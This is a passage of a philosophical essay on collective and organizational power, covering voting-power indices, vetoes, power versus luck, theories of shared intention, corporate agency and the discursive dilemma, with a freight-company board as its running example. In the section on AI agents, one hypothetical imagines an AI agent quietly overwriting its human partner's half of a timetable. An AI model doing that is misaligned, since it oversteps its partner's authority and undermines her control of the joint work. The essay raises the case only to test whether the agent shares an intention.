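Some decisions do follow the rule in the first row, though it may look odd for a board. Leech mentions raising a fire alarm, which any one person can do, and polluting a stream, which any one farmer along it can do. Each director's Banzhaf value is 1/16 under both this rule and unanimity, so the five values add up to 5/16 in both cases. Yet the board's power to act is 31 times greater under this rule than under unanimity, so the members' Banzhaf values do not add up to the power of the board.

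The individualist has a better formula available. Leech shows that P × A = I × (1 − A), because both sides equal the number of coalitions in which the member's vote is critical, divided by the number of all coalitions. Rearranging gives

A = I / (P + I)

Under unanimity P is 1 and I is 1/31, so A is 1/32, the correct value. The board's power can therefore be calculated from the two powers of a single director, as long as that director's vote can sometimes change the outcome. This supports the individualist, but the calculation isn't addition. It works only because the same rule determines both the director's powers and the board's.

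Another well-known measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, does give values that always add up to one. Each of the five directors gets 1/5 under every rule in the table, so the index cannot reflect how much weaker unanimity makes the board. The index comes from the theory of games in which the winners divide a prize, and Coleman objected that most collective decisions are not like that. For example, directors who close a depot have usually not won anything they can share out.

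### Vetoes at the IMF and the United Nations

Britain and the United States argued about this trade-off between blocking and acting when they were planning the International Monetary Fund in 1943. The Americans, who would have 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require a four-fifths majority. Leech recounts that John Maynard Keynes preferred simple majorities and warned that the American rule would limit the United States' power to change things as much as it increased its power to stop them. The Americans got their special majorities. Leech calculates that at the 85% now needed for some decisions, the United States has total power to prevent action, but its other powers and those of the other leading members are close to zero.

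*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had left it almost unable to act from the start, and that enlarging it made it even less able to act. The Council began with 11 members. A substantive resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of 2,048 possible coalitions could pass one, or 2.8%. With 15 members and nine required votes, the figure is 2.6%. Both figures count abstentions as votes against.

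### What the counts leave out

The Banzhaf measure and Coleman's three measures treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested that assumption on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) and rejected it. If people voted at random, a voter in an electorate 100 times as large would be about a tenth as likely to cast the deciding vote. In real elections, the voter was closer to a hundredth as likely to do so, because large electorates produce fewer close results than random voting would.

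Leech defends the assumption on the grounds that it represents each member's right to vote either way, not how members behave. Coleman likewise thought that the power given by the rules was useful for predicting behaviour but not sufficient by itself. The assumption seems good enough for comparing majority rule with unanimity, since that comparison concerns only the effect of the rule. It is much less useful for finding out who runs the company, because each of the five directors still has a Banzhaf value of 0.38 even if they all always follow the chief executive.

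The table also ignores the chief executive, who can keep a closure off the agenda by not proposing it. One can add her as a sixth player whose yes vote is the proposal. The winning coalitions are then 16 of 64, so the power to act is 0.25. Her Banzhaf value is 0.5 and each director's falls to 0.19. But this still reduces her choice to yes or no. It misses her power to pick this depot out of 40, or to offer the board a closure when it would have preferred to sell some trucks. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, treats yes-or-no votes as the common framework for the standard indices and richer decisions as a separate problem. (With several linked questions, majority judgments can even contradict one another.)

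The Banzhaf measure also seems to understate the power of a veto, since it assigns only 0.06 to a director who can block any proposal under unanimity. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) sets out five conditions that a measure should meet when some members have vetoes. The Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. Abizadeh and Vetta's own measure, introduced in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021), meets all five. It gives partial credit to votes that help to produce a result without deciding it. They also chose the conditions, so the result will mainly persuade readers who already find those conditions plausible.

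### Power and luck

Suppose Ames wants to close the depot. If the other four directors vote at random, at least three of them vote yes in 5 of the 16 possible combinations, and the depot closes whatever Ames does. Ames's own yes vote raises the chance of closure to 11/16. The political theorist Brian Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", here 5/16, and the increase from trying "decisiveness", here 6/16. Now suppose each colleague has a 90% chance of voting yes. Ames's luck rises to about 0.95 and Ames's decisiveness falls to about 0.05, so Ames nearly always gets the desired result, but rarely because of Ames's own vote.

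Barry and the political scientist Keith Dowding held that success of this kind is not power. A person's power, as Dowding defines it, does not change when other people's preferences change. In an interview with Boag, he said that voters who are always in the majority have no more voting power than those who always lose, although one might think of the majority as powerful as a group.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, give an example of the widest possible gap between a group's power and its members' power. In every referendum, 2,000,001 white voters support white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters oppose it. No single vote would change the result, so every voter has zero chance of casting the deciding vote. Yet the white voters as a group decide every referendum, so the group's power cannot be the sum of its members' chances of casting the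 deciding vote.

Abizadeh thinks this undercounts the power of individuals in the majority. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he argues that an account that ignores the "power of numbers" doesn't explain the inequality persistent minorities face. On his view, a member of the majority has more power because others are disposed to act in concert with her.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that this would be true only if the other white voters would also have voted no if one of them had. Nothing in the example supports that, since no voter influences anyone else's vote. They compare the case to that of a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but it would have rained without them.

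They also describe five voters, one of whom, here called Ellis, is usually outvoted. Suppose Ames and Brandt always vote against Ellis, while Cole and Dunn both side with Ellis 40% of the time and with Ames and Brandt otherwise. Ellis loses 60% of the votes but wins the rest three to two, and changing Ellis's vote would reverse each of those wins. Ames wins 60% of the votes, always four to one, and never casts a deciding vote. So Ellis has more influence than Ames despite losing more often. This remains true if one gives partial credit to votes that were not decisive, as Abizadeh does.

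Dowding extended the idea of luck to whole groups. He gave Boag the example of British farmers after the Second World War, who made up about 2% of voters but still got much of what they wanted from both Conservative and Labour governments. One explanation was that governments wanted a strong farming sector for their own strategic reasons. Dowding calls such groups systematically lucky, because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. He says capitalists are systematically lucky too, though he accepts that they may also be powerful.

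Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, object that luck which recurs systematically is hardly luck. Capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on investment. Lukes and Haglund also point to Scandinavia, where political choices left capitalists with less power than elsewhere, and argue that calling the arrangement luck leaves it unexplained. Dowding answers in the interview that luck is more than chance. He agrees that privilege reproduces itself, but thinks that anyone who wants to stop this needs to know whether people are acting to preserve that privilege.

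Dowding's useful test for telling power from luck is to ask what a group could do if somebody challenged its interests. Suppose the town council has always kept local taxes low because the councillors dislike taxes, and a new council then raises them. If the freight company could respond by threatening to leave, it had power all along. If it could only pay the higher taxes, it had been lucky. Lukes and Haglund are still right that the test takes the present situation as given and doesn't explain how the company became able to make that threat.

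### Whether a rule is only a relation among people

An individualist can accept the whole table and reply again that a voting rule is only a relation among individuals, so it's no surprise that changing it changes their powers. Abizadeh similarly describes social structures as social relations that people stabilize through shared rules, expectations and practices.

This is probably right about what rules consist of, but some of the people involved are not members of the company. Suppose the company's charter requires "the consent of the board" for a closure, and everyone has always taken this to mean a majority. A court then rules that it means all five directors. The directors' habits and wishes have not changed, but three of them can no longer close a depot without the other two. Facts about individuals still determine the company's power, as ontological individualism requires, but some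 of those individuals are outsiders.

Lukes and Haglund raise a related objection to what they call brute reductionism, which treats institutions as a cover for people's pursuit of their own interests. They distinguish the brute power of a strong personality or a good bargaining position from institutional power, which exists only through rules. When a judge declares a company bankrupt, people comply because they accept the rules that make her a judge, and her own wishes are supposed to be irrelevant.

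An individualist can still avoid brute reductionism by saying that the directors hold the power jointly. Any three of the five directors hold it under majority rule, and only all five together hold it under unanimity. The individualist must then give up the idea that the company's power is a sum of individual powers, and accept that a group can hold a power that none of its members has, even if the group has never agreed on anything.

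### Groups that could act but don't

That requirement is easy to accept for three directors, who lose nothing by raising a hand, but the 60 drivers at the depot would each lose $500 in pay by striking. Suppose the company will keep the depot open if at least 40 of them strike, and each driver would gain $5,000 from keeping the job. If 45 of a driver's colleagues strike, the depot stays open whether or not the driver joins them, and if only 20 do, it closes either way. Striking is therefore worth the lost pay only if the chance that exactly 39 others will strike is more than one in ten. All 60 may go to work as a result, in which case the depot closes.

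It is hard to say whether these drivers had the power to save the depot. Peter Morriss distinguishes ability, which is what someone could do in suitable circumstances, from ableness, which is what they can do in their actual circumstances. The drivers seem to have had the ability but not the ableness.

Dowding puts such problems of collective action at the centre of his account of power. He warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. The drivers, for example, can fail even if the company does nothing.

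Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful people often help to create these problems. They note that United States law gives workers who try to form a union little protection against dismissal, and that companies can afford to prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money. If the freight company could dismiss every striker, at a cost of $10,000 to each, no driver would gain by striking, even one who was certain to be the fortieth. In a similar case from Ingham and Kolodny, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union. They think it would be "a cruel joke" for him to tell each worker that she and the others together have the power to bring in the union, though they don't deny that the workers have this power as a group. Both sides can be right about different cases. Which kind of case the depot is depends on whether the drivers would still have gone to work if the company had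 made no threats.

A union could change the outcome by fining members $600 for working during a strike that a majority voted for. Striking would then cost each driver less than working, whatever the others did. The same 60 people would have gained a power by adopting a rule, much as the directors lost one. But somebody has to set up the union and collect the fines, and each driver would again prefer to leave that to someone else. Drivers do form unions, so these calculations must leave something out. Perhaps some drivers strike because they have decided to do it together, without working out whether 39 others will.

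## Whether shared intentions explain organizational power, and whether AI can share them

Suppose none of the depot's 60 drivers turns up for work one morning. The trucks stand idle whether the drivers are on strike or each has stayed at home because of heavy snow, but the drivers are doing something together only if they are on strike. Two people walking together differ in the same way from two strangers who happen to walk side by side.

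The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a similar pair of cases from Searle. In one, people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In the other, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance. Searle concluded that the cases differ in what the people intend.

An individualist who says that three directors hold a power jointly has to explain this difference. If acting together requires only the ordinary intentions of individual people, related in the right way, then joint power is fairly easy to explain. If it requires something that only a group can have, the reduction already faces a problem with the three directors, before it is applied to whole companies.

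People share an intention when they intend to do something together rather than separately. A shared intention may explain how people come to use a power that none of them has alone. But it isn't itself a power, since two directors can share an intention to close the depot and still lack the third vote.

### Bratman's conditions

Two of the freight company's dispatchers, Flynn and Gray, are drawing up next year's timetable together. In *Shared Agency* (2014), the philosopher Michael Bratman tried to build shared intentions like theirs entirely out of the attitudes of individuals. He limited himself to small-scale activities, such as singing a duet or building a boat. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig sets out his conditions in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*. For the two dispatchers, they are:

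1. Flynn intends that the two of them draw up the timetable, and so does Gray. Each also intends that they do it because both of them intend it, by responding to each other's plans, and with detailed plans that fit together.
2. Each believes that they will succeed if both keep this intention, and that each will keep it only if the other does.
3. Each would in fact drop the intention if the other did.
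4. All this is common knowledge. Each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
5. The intention leads them to produce the timetable by adjusting to each other as they work.

The first four conditions are meant to be enough for a shared intention, and the fifth covers acting on it. Flynn and Gray don't have to agree on everything at the start. If she wants every truck back by 8 p.m. and he wants night runs, they can still share the intention as long as each intends to settle the conflict. They can also have different reasons for sharing it. For example, members of rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

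It is hard to say how well people's plans must fit together for them to share an intention. Ludwig imagines two gangsters from rival families in Miami, each of whom intends that they both go to New York. Each plans to lure the other to a deserted lot and drive him to New York in the trunk of a car. Their plans fit together until they reach the lot, but they clearly don't share an intention to go to New York. But requiring a perfect fit seems too strict. Two people who agree to paint a house, starting on opposite sides, may misunderstand where one of them is to start and still paint it together.

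Ludwig also doubts that the second, third and fourth conditions are necessary. When the stakes are high, people may intend to do something together while thinking they will probably fail, and if they succeed, it seems they did it together intentionally. He may well be right about what a shared intention is, but common knowledge still matters for power. If 45 drivers all intend to strike together but none knows that the others intend to, they will probably go to work.

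David Velleman raised a different problem, which is that a person can apparently intend only what she thinks is up to her. Ames can intend to vote for the closure, but whether the board closes the depot isn't up to Ames. Velleman suggested that each person intends the joint action on condition that the others do too. Critics replied that if everyone's intention depends on everyone else's, perhaps nobody is committed to anything. Bratman answered that someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if she can reasonably predict sun. Likewise, Ames can intend that the board close the depot if Ames can reasonably predict that Brandt and Cole will vote yes. This seems a good answer, and it means that people can together intend a result that none of them has the power to bring about alone.

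### Searle's we-intentions and Ludwig's reduction

Searle thought that no set of ordinary intentions is enough to make an action joint. He was criticizing an earlier account, which said that a person takes part in a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes that the action can succeed, and believes that the others believe this too. Searle imagined business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue only his own profit, and believes that this is how he will do his part in helping humanity. The graduates meet the earlier account's conditions, but they aren't acting together.

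This was why he treated intentions of the form "we intend" as basic. He thought these we-intentions are in the heads of individuals, not in a group mind, and that a person can have one even if nobody else is involved. Someone who thinks he is helping to push a stalled car can intend that "we" push it even if he is hallucinating the other people.

The graduates are a less serious problem for Bratman, because they don't intend to fit their plans together or to succeed through one another's intentions. Even if Searle is right that we-intentions are basic, only individuals have them, so an individualist about power can accept his account.

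Ludwig's reduction starts from the meaning of sentences. "Flynn and Gray drew up the timetable" means that there was a single event of drawing up the timetable and that both were agents of it. The sentence can be true without the pair being a third agent. If they did it intentionally, each had an ordinary intention that they do it according to a shared plan.

Ludwig then extends this analysis to institutions, as Bratman explains in his review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court ruled that segregation was constitutional. Ludwig takes this to mean that there was one event, the ruling, and that its agents were the court's members at the time. Rules that enough people collectively accept determine who the members are.

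Most organizations act through only a few of their members, or through outsiders. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, starts with the simplest case, a spokesperson who reads out a message her group has given her. Her words count as the group's announcement because the group has authorized her and the audience accepts her role. Other authorized agents have more freedom. If a man lets someone else manage his investments, he counts as buying the shares she picks, although he didn't intend to buy those shares in particular. An authorized agent may also be able to authorize others.

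The freight company's shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who appoints the depot manager. On Ludwig's account, every shareholder is in some sense an agent of what the manager does in the company's name, even one who has never heard of the depot or who bought her first share yesterday. Ludwig's reason is that people who join an organization accept its structure, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print.

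Bratman finds some results of Ludwig's account odd. For example, Ludwig takes a corporation's members to be its shareholders, so when we say the company acted, we aren't directly talking about the agency of a manager who owns no shares.

A bigger difficulty is that Ludwig may have shown that the company's actions are actions of its members without showing that its power is theirs. The new shareholder may count as an agent of the closure, but she can't determine whether it happens, so by Gilabert's definition she has no power over it.

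### Joint commitment and the we-mode

Margaret Gilbert thinks the reductive accounts leave out what people who act together owe each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger who happened to be walking beside him would not be. Gilbert infers that Jack and Sue have a joint commitment. They form it when each openly expresses readiness to commit, and neither can end it without the other's agreement.

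Bratman accepts that such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. When they exist, he explains them by a moral principle that people should meet expectations they have deliberately created. He also describes a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together, and argues that the plunderer can hardly have an obligation to look harder for loot. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have an obligation, but not a moral one. In her view, even people coerced into joining have obligations of this kind.

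Many philosophers find this too strong, especially the rule that nobody can withdraw alone. Some also think the account is circular, because telling each other that they are ready already looks like something people do together.

Even so, Gilbert seems to have noticed something real about strikes. A driver who goes back to work on the second day will probably face complaints from colleagues, who will feel that he has let them down, not just miscalculated. If drivers expect this, a strike may hold even when each would save money by going to work. Gilbert treats joint commitment as basic, so she doesn't reduce it to personal commitments. But its parties are still the drivers, and an individualist can say that they hold the power together.

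Raimo Tuomela, who co-wrote the account that Searle attacked, later moved much further from individualism. In his *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, he distinguishes people who act as private persons, in the "I-mode", from people who act as members of a group, in the "we-mode". Someone in the we-mode acts for a reason that the group has accepted, is committed to it along with the other members, and has a goal that is met for one member only if it is met for all. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) describe such people as asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?"

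Tuomela's main argument that the difference matters uses a simple game. Suppose Flynn and Gray must each choose between a new and an old program for their half of the timetable, without talking first. The halves fit together only if both choose the same program, and the new one gives a better result.

| | Gray chooses new | Gray chooses old |
|---|---|---|
| Flynn chooses new | 3 each | 0 each |
| Flynn chooses old | 0 each | 1 each |

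If Flynn asks what she should do, the answer depends on what Gray will do. If he chooses the new program with probability q, she can expect 3q from the new program and 1 − q from the old one, so the new one is better if q is more than 1/4. But she can't work out q from the game, and Gray has the same problem. If she instead asks what the two of them should do, they should obviously both choose the new program, so she chooses it.

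Ludwig criticized this argument in *Methodological Individualism, The We-mode, and Team Reasoning* (2016). If Flynn and Gray both want the best result for the pair, know this about each other, and can see that one result is best, each can work out what to choose without any special mode of reasoning. If no single result is best, asking what "we" should do won't help them either.

Tuomela answers that some risk always remains when individuals do the choosing. He relies on a theorem by the economist Michael Bacharach. Suppose it is certain that both players aim at the good of the pair. If they reason as individuals, both choosing new and both choosing old are equilibria, meaning that neither player has a reason to switch alone. If they reason as a team, only both choosing new is an equilibrium.

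Ludwig seems right about two colleagues who know each other well, since neither would seriously expect the other to pick the old program. Tuomela has a point that ordinary game theory doesn't rule out that choice, but this concerns how people reason, and Flynn is still the one asking what "we" should do. Tuomela concedes that individualistic conditions can imitate the we-mode to some extent, and that people who keep their agreements can sometimes achieve the same results.

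He nevertheless treats the group as the primary chooser. A review of his book *Social Ontology* objects that if individual intentions are real and collective ones are only "as if" constructions, then the collective ones are arguably not intentions at all. If so, it is hard to see how the group could do the choosing.

Team reasoning can also help the 60 drivers. If all of them strike, each loses $500 and gains $5,000, so together they are $270,000 better off than if nobody strikes. A driver who asks what "we" should do will therefore strike. But if only 30 drivers reason this way, they lose their pay and the depot still closes. Team reasoning gives the drivers the power to save the depot only if at least 40 of them can be expected to use it.

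### Staff who do not share the aim

Bratman's conditions could fit a board of five well. But suppose the freight company has 8,000 employees. After the board votes to close the depot, a clerk in another city cancels the depot's electricity contract, and a driver takes away the last pallets. The clerk has never heard of the driver, and the driver hates the closure and wants only to be paid. Neither intends that the company close the depot, and if the driver resigned, the clerk would carry on. They meet almost none of Bratman's conditions, but the closure depends on work like theirs.

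Governments have staff like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a physics student whose research is funded by the American effort to win the space race. He does useful work for it but cares only about his career, his family and his mortgage. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro imagined judges who took their posts just to collect a salary.

Bratman uses Shapiro's example of the judges to object to Ludwig's account. On that account, members of an institution accept its rules, which involves intending that people follow them together. A judge who intends only to do what she is paid for would then not be a member of the state. Ludwig doubts that there are such judges, because people who work in government have accepted their roles. But the driver recognizes what the role requires without intending that the institution work. Tuomela thinks the we-mode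 is especially useful for understanding large organized groups, but the driver doesn't think of the closure as "our goal" either.

Bratman himself suggests a better answer. Some people in an organization share an intention, and they set up pay or lines of authority so that others will respond as they intend. The driver's private intention to earn a wage is then part of the same web of intentions as the directors' shared intention to close the depot. In Abizadeh's terms, the directors are the agent and the driver is one of the helpers.

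This is a fairly good result for the individualist, who no longer has to claim that 8,000 people share an intention. But the present directors took over most of this web from earlier managers, who had built up the payroll, contracts and habits of obedience, and a new board would take it over too. The directors' shared intention explains how they use the power to close depots much better than it explains why that power was there when they joined the board.

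Ludwig concludes that we need not believe in institutional agents. He thinks an agent needs a large network of connected attitudes, whereas a committee's mind "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) gives a similarly deflationary account of talk about what corporations do. Bratman is less sure that the reduction eliminates institutional agents. He thinks it might instead explain what their agency consists in, as a theory of the mental processes behind action explains a person's agency without denying that she acts. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organizations have enough connected attitudes to be group agents.

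### An AI agent as a partner

Gray now retires, and Flynn draws up the timetable with an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can work towards a goal in many steps, such as reading freight records, running calculations and sending messages. Flynn can check several of Bratman's conditions by watching what the agent does.

On Monday, she and the AI agent agree that no truck will leave before six in the morning. On Thursday, the agent finds a cheaper route that leaves at five. If it rejects that route because of Monday's decision and looks for savings elsewhere, its plan works much as Bratman thinks intentions do, because it persists, rules out conflicting options, and leads to a search for other means. If the agent proposes the five o'clock departure because Monday's decision is no longer in the text it is working from, it had no lasting intention. An agent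 that keeps the decision in a file could still have a lasting intention, since Gray also kept a diary.

The AI agent must also intend that the two of them draw up the timetable, which is harder to establish. Flynn could test this by giving it a chance to improve the timetable by quietly overwriting her half. If it does so, it may be aiming only at a good timetable. If it proposes the change instead, then accepts her refusal and plans around it, that is some evidence that it intends them to make the timetable together. This evidence isn't conclusive, because its developers may have trained it to ask permission.

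Responding to a partner is probably the easiest condition to meet. If Flynn takes a truck out of service, the AI agent can reroute the freight, much as a navigation app finds a new route when a road closes. But Bratman requires partners to respond to each other's plans as well as to what has already happened. If Flynn says she plans to hire two drivers in March, a good partner will leave room for them in the April timetable.

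Common knowledge is less straightforward. Flynn and the AI agent may both have access to everything they have written to each other, but she may not know which parts the agent is still using, and it may not be able to tell what she has read. If the agent writes "I know that you know about the March hires", that is weak evidence of common knowledge, because language models learn from text in which people write such things. It would be better evidence if the agent stopped explaining what both of them had already used and drew her attention to facts that only it had seen.

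Many AI agents would probably fail the condition that each partner's intention depends on the other's. If Flynn loses interest, the program may keep working until it finishes or somebody stops it. On Ludwig's view, this wouldn't rule out a shared intention.

Suppose the AI agent stops on Thursday with half the timetable unfinished. Flynn would be annoyed, but it is hard to see what the agent could owe her. If anyone owes her something, it is more likely the company that supplied the agent or the colleague who switched it off. She does not seem to owe the agent anything either if she abandons the project. Without such obligations, Flynn and the agent are not acting together on Gilbert's account, though they still could be on Bratman's, which does not require them.

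### What the conditions require of a mind

Bratman identifies intentions largely by the role they play in planning, so on a functional reading of his conditions for shared intention, an AI agent could meet them whether or not it has experiences. The relevant evidence is how the agent acts over weeks of work, including when plans change and when it could gain by ignoring its partner.

Searle would not have accepted this. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, he held that running a program isn't enough for understanding, so a program that passed all of Flynn's tests could still have no intentions. His account still allows Flynn to have a we-intention about the timetable, just as the man with the imaginary helpers can have one about the car. Her feeling that she and the AI agent are working together is therefore very weak evidence that the agent has any intentions.

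Ludwig's requirement of a network of connected attitudes doesn't mention consciousness. In his view, a committee fails it because it has too few attitudes. A language model can give an answer on almost any subject, but it could fail the requirement if its answers don't fit together. If the AI agent agrees that drivers need rest stops and then plans routes without them, it is doubtful that it believes what it wrote.

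Something can have moral standing without being able to make joint commitments. A horse is conscious, and people can wrong it, but it can't jointly commit with others to deliver the mail. Because the obligations Gilbert describes are not moral ones, an AI agent might be able to have them without having interests that matter morally. Others would still have to be able to hold it to its commitments. Correcting a program so that it produces better timetables seems different from holding it to account, although the difference is hard to state exactly.

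### Strasser's middle ground

Philosophers' conditions for joint action may be too demanding. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, argues that these conditions describe ideal cases rare in everyday life. They would exclude many things that adults do with small children, who lack a sophisticated understanding of other people's minds. She accepts that talking to a language model is not a full social interaction, but denies that it is always mere tool use.

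She proposes a category of asymmetric joint actions, in which the partners don't need equal abilities. These actions require minimal forms of agency and coordination. To coordinate, a partner must be able to anticipate what the other will do next, but this can be automatic and need not involve words. Coordination also requires a minimal sense of commitment, for which either an expectation or a motivation is enough. In the most minimal case, only the human partner has this sense of commitment.

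Strasser recognizes that a third category would create two new borders, each with its own unclear cases. She therefore prefers a gradual scale, with tool use at one end, interactions between adults at the other, and interactions with machines, animals and infants in between.

This describes Flynn's situation better than calling the AI agent a tool does, because the agent anticipates that she will reject night runs and a tool such as a spreadsheet does not. The comparison with children is less convincing, because a child who is left to finish a game alone may be hurt, and usually grows up to take on obligations. It is also doubtful that a commitment on one side is enough for two parties to share anything. Strasser mentions users of the chatbot Replika who felt in 2023, after an update, that they had lost their best friend. Their attachment was real, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was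 committed to them.

She also has an ethical worry that if people treat machines as mere tools, no one may be to blame for some harms, because the humans have an excuse and the machine is exempt. That is a good reason to want clearer rules about responsibility, but it isn't evidence that the machine is a partner.

### Extending power without sharing it

Even if the AI agent fails all these conditions, it can greatly increase Flynn's power. She used to need Gray's help to produce a timetable, which he could refuse. With the AI agent she can produce one alone, and perhaps cover all 40 depots. If it is not an agent, it is, like the trucks, part of what Dahl called the base of power, and not one of the helpers in Abizadeh's form.

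The power to make the timetable then belongs to people, though not only to Flynn. Her manager can take the program away from her, and its supplier may be able to change how it works. Gray and his fellow dispatchers have lost bargaining power. They could once have agreed to strike until the company gave them a raise, but an AI agent that cannot share an intention cannot join such an agreement, and the company can use it to keep operating without them.

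Even if the AI agent fails the conditions for sharing an intention, it could still have power of its own, since someone who never plans anything with other people can still bring things about alone.

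## When an organization is an agent in its own right

Suppose Ames votes to close the depot because a developer who wants the land has offered Ames a job. Brandt votes the same way to please the chief executive, and Cole to end the meeting. The minutes record that the depot was losing money and that company policy is to close such depots. The philosopher Peter French argued that in cases like this a company can act for a reason of its own, even if nobody who voted for the decision shared that reason.

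In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), French calls the arrangement by which a company makes decisions its corporate internal decision structure. It includes a chart of positions, which shows who answers to whom and who may decide what. It also includes rules for recognizing a decision as the company's, usually by checking that it went through the right steps and fits the company's policies. If three directors agree over lunch to close a depot, the company has not decided to close it until they vote for it at a properly called meeting. In French's view, the structure turns the directors' acts into an act of the company, and the policy supplies the company's reason.

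Critics replied that such charts often fail to describe how companies make decisions, much as Dahl had warned. French could answer that the relevant structure is the one people actually follow. A harder problem is that directors can decide on private grounds and add a respectable reason to the minutes afterwards. The policy is the company's real reason only if it affects what the directors decide. If the company keeps a profitable depot open even though three directors would gain from closing it, that is good evidence that it acts on its policy.

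### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

French's account needs a general test for when something is an agent. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives one that builds on his work with Philip Pettit and applies equally to people, animals and organizations. An agent meets these conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals.
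- It can respond to information and pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

The freight company seems to meet the conditions for agency. Its approved accounts and forecasts work as beliefs, its budget and policies work as goals, and it can act through its staff. It plans shorter routes if fuel prices rise and changes them back if prices fall. By contrast, List holds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

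List accepts that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting these conditions, since it registers the temperature, has a target and adjusts the heating. A thermostat has no power by Gilabert's definition, because it cannot determine anything voluntarily. So a company could be an agent in this minimal sense and still have no power.

A company has far more beliefs and goals to keep consistent than a thermostat does. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are conversable agents, roughly meaning that others can reason with them, and that this makes them fit to be held responsible. A town council cannot reason with a freight company that calls its depot a drain on profits in one letter and profitable in the next. Consistency is hard for a company because its beliefs come from several people who disagree.

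### Five directors and two questions

Suppose the company's policy is to close a depot if and only if it loses money (P) and another depot can take its traffic (Q). The directors have read the same reports and reached different conclusions.

| Director | It loses money (P) | Another depot can take its traffic (Q) | It should close (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
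| Cole | Yes | No | No |
| Dunn | No | Yes | No |
| Ellis | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 |

The directors' opinions can lead to opposite results, depending on what the board votes on. If the board votes on P and Q and then applies its policy, both claims pass and the depot closes, although three of the five directors think it should stay open. If the board votes only on closure, the depot stays open.

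Voting only on closure looks more democratic, but it leaves the company unable to explain its decision. Cole votes to keep the depot because no other depot can take its traffic, and Dunn because it makes money. Ellis rejects both reasons and votes to close it. The depot stays open, though neither reason for keeping it has majority support. If the board also votes on the reasons, it agrees that another depot can take the traffic and that this one does not make money, yet it rejects the closure that its own policy then requires.

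Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and point out that it can also arise from votes a group takes at different times. For example, a political party promises by majority vote in January to cut taxes, and again by majority vote in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises affect the answer. The freight company's board could likewise accept P in January and Q in June, then find in September that most directors reject the closure these decisions require.

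### Why another voting rule would not help

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They assume that each member's judgments are complete, which means that the member accepts either a claim or its denial on every question. The judgments are also consistent and include whatever follows logically from them. The group's judgments should meet the same standard, and the procedure for reaching them should satisfy some further conditions:

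- It works for every combination of rational opinions that the members might have.
- It treats members alike, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions.
- It treats claims alike. The group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept it, and if the same members accept two claims, the group accepts both or neither.

The theorem is that no procedure can do all this when two or more people judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q".

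The freight company's board shows why. Ames, Brandt and Cole accept P. Ames, Brandt and Dunn accept Q. Cole, Dunn and Ellis accept "not both P and Q". Each claim therefore has three supporters. A procedure that treats members alike and claims alike must give the same answer on claims with equal numbers of supporters, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the board contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the board must accept "both P and Q", since its judgments have to be complete. But P follows from that, and the board has just rejected P. This holds whether the procedure requires a simple majority, two-thirds or anything else.

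The argument also works for larger odd-numbered boards. If new directors join in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other neither, the three claims still have equal support. For an even-numbered board, an even split is enough. If half the directors accept "both P and Q" and half deny it, the procedure has to accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

### How organizations stay consistent

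A board that wants to stay consistent therefore has to give something up. One possibility is that its members' opinions converge. Suppose discussion persuades Dunn that no other depot can take the traffic. The directors could then line up in the order Ames, Brandt, Cole, Dunn, Ellis, with the supporters of each claim together at one end. Majority votes now accept P, reject Q and reject closure, which is consistent and matches the opinions of Cole, in the middle. List and Pettit report a theorem that this always happens when an odd number of members line up in this way. Such cases give no support to a non-reductive account, because the board's opinions are those of its middle member.

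The board could instead require a majority of more than two-thirds, which prevents contradictions when there are three questions to settle. But that means four votes out of five, and no claim in the table has four supporters, so the board would have no opinion about the depot. List and Pettit warn that a group that could act only when its members largely agreed would usually get nothing done.

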